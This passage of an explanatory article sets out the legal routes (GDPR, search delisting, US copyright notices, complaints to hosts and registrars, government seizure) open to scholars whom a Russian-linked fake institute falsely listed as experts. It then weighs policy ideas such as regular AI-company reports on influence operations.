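The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. An organisation normally has one month to respond, and a request costs nothing. A person who gets no answer can complain to a national data-protection authority.

Polčák, who works in Brno, is better placed to use the GDPR than the three scholars in the table. Aaronson and Howell work outside the EU, and IBI has no known office in the EU. Samad works partly in Britain, which kept very similar rules after leaving the EU, but IBI's copy of his article didn't name him, so there was no false statement about him to correct. The GDPR does not cover Shlomo Avineri or Jiang Ping because they have died.

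Even in Polčák's case, the GDPR might not apply to IBI. It covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, and having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. IBI's German and French material suggests that it wanted European readers. But IBI could answer that it offered Polčák nothing, and that its list was journalism or academic expression, for which the GDPR allows exemptions. Most importantly, IBI could ignore the authority's letter.

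A search engine is easier to reach. In December 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must remove a result from searches for a person's name if that person shows the page is manifestly inaccurate. Polčák could send Google his denial and a page from his university. If Google removed the result, IBI's page would stay online, but a European colleague who searched his name would be much less likely to find it.

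### Copyright notices

Copyright law gives the quickest results because it puts pressure on companies not involved in the false claim. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects a hosting company from liability for a customer's infringement if, among other things, it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the copy, and the sender must state under penalty of perjury that they are acting for the copyright owner. Search engines accept similar notices.

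Samad can very probably use this, because IBI broke his licence by crediting someone else. Under the current version of the licence, 4.0, permission ends automatically when someone breaks the terms, but returns if they fix the problem within 30 days of discovering it. If IBI learned of the error from OpenAI's report on 25 August, it had until 24 September to put Samad's name on the article. Nobody has reported whether it did.

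The Migration Policy Institute could also send a notice. It does not let other websites post whole publications, so replacing Howell's name with Hooper's did not make IBI's copy lawful. Howell has no rights in the brief. She could object to copying of her photograph only if she owned its copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer.

Aaronson is in a weaker position. If the Centre for International Governance Innovation published her article under an open licence, IBI may have been allowed to repost it under her name. If not, she or the centre could have the copy removed, but the false claim that she was IBI's expert would remain.

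IBI could dispute a notice, and the host could then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner went to court. But the person disputing the notice would have to give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of an American federal court. IBI answered Le Monde in an unsigned statement, so it might prefer losing the article to naming someone.

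American law also penalizes supplying false information about who wrote a work. Under Section 1202 of the same act, courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. The claimant must prove that the publisher knew the information was false and intended to help or conceal infringement. Howell's page looks too much like a mistake to meet that standard. Samad might have a better case, but would need to know how the Nottingham professor's name got onto his article.

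### Hosts and registrars

Anyone can complain to the company that hosts a website or to the registrar that sold its domain name. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects hosts from liability for what their customers write. Section 230 does not cover federal copyright claims, so a host has more reason to act on a notice from Samad than on a letter from Aaronson. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, and a host that fails to act on a sufficiently precise report can be liable.

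Registrars have even less reason to act. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, requires them to deal with phishing, malware and a few other technical abuses, but not false biographies. Its procedure for taking over a disputed address would not help either, because the claimant needs a trademark that resembles the address, and "ibi.institute" contains no scholar's name.

Governments can do more. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses used by Doppelgänger. An American company, Identity Digital, runs the ".institute" ending, so an American court order could probably reach IBI's address as well. There is no public proof that the Social Design Agency owned IBI, but such proof would matter a great deal because US sanctions bar American companies from serving the agency.

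For most listed scholars, the sensible, low-effort first steps are to save the page, send IBI a short email asking it to remove the listing, and publish a denial on their own university page, where colleagues and search engines will find it. The email may achieve nothing, but it makes it harder for IBI to claim later that it didn't know.

### What Aaronson and Brandt want changed

Aaronson told Fortune that there was little federal regulation to deal with such cases and that the problem needed to be handled from the top. She blamed the Trump administration for "doing nothing to effectively govern" AI.

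She is right that individuals in her position get little federal help. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since April 2024 bans false claims of affiliation with government bodies and businesses. As adopted, it does not cover individuals, though the commission proposed adding them that year. In 2025 the government also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, the offices most likely to have noticed IBI.

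It is less clear that regulating AI would have helped her, since copying her article and calling her an expert required no AI. A rule against false affiliation, with an agency that accepted complaints, would have helped her more.

Disclosure laws would not have done much either, because people who use VPNs to hide that they are in Russia would not have registered. The filing that helped expose the Hanover Institute, which The Guardian describes, came from an American company willing to obey the law.

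More modestly, Brandt asks AI companies to publish regular reports on the influence operations they find, as social media companies have learned to do. Such reports would create a public record, give journalists and researchers leads, and help other companies act.

The IBI case supports her on all three points. Meta removed its part of the network after OpenAI shared information, and reporters used OpenAI's findings to reach Aaronson and other listed scholars. OpenAI has also continued to publish its findings. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes its report of 8 October on "Dark Clark", an operation run from Russia and aimed at Latin America. The operators impersonated officials, planted false stories in real media and ran a fake research organisation. OpenAI alone reported on two such institutes in six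 weeks, which suggests that other AI companies could find more.

But AI companies can report only what they see. If IBI's promoters had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no accounts to investigate, and the false listings might still be unknown. Companies also choose which cases to publish and how much evidence to show, so reporting on a regular schedule would not by itself let outsiders check their findings.

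Companies that publish reports like OpenAI's could help scholars more if they also wrote to the people whose names they found. Polčák might then not have had to learn about his listing from a journalist.
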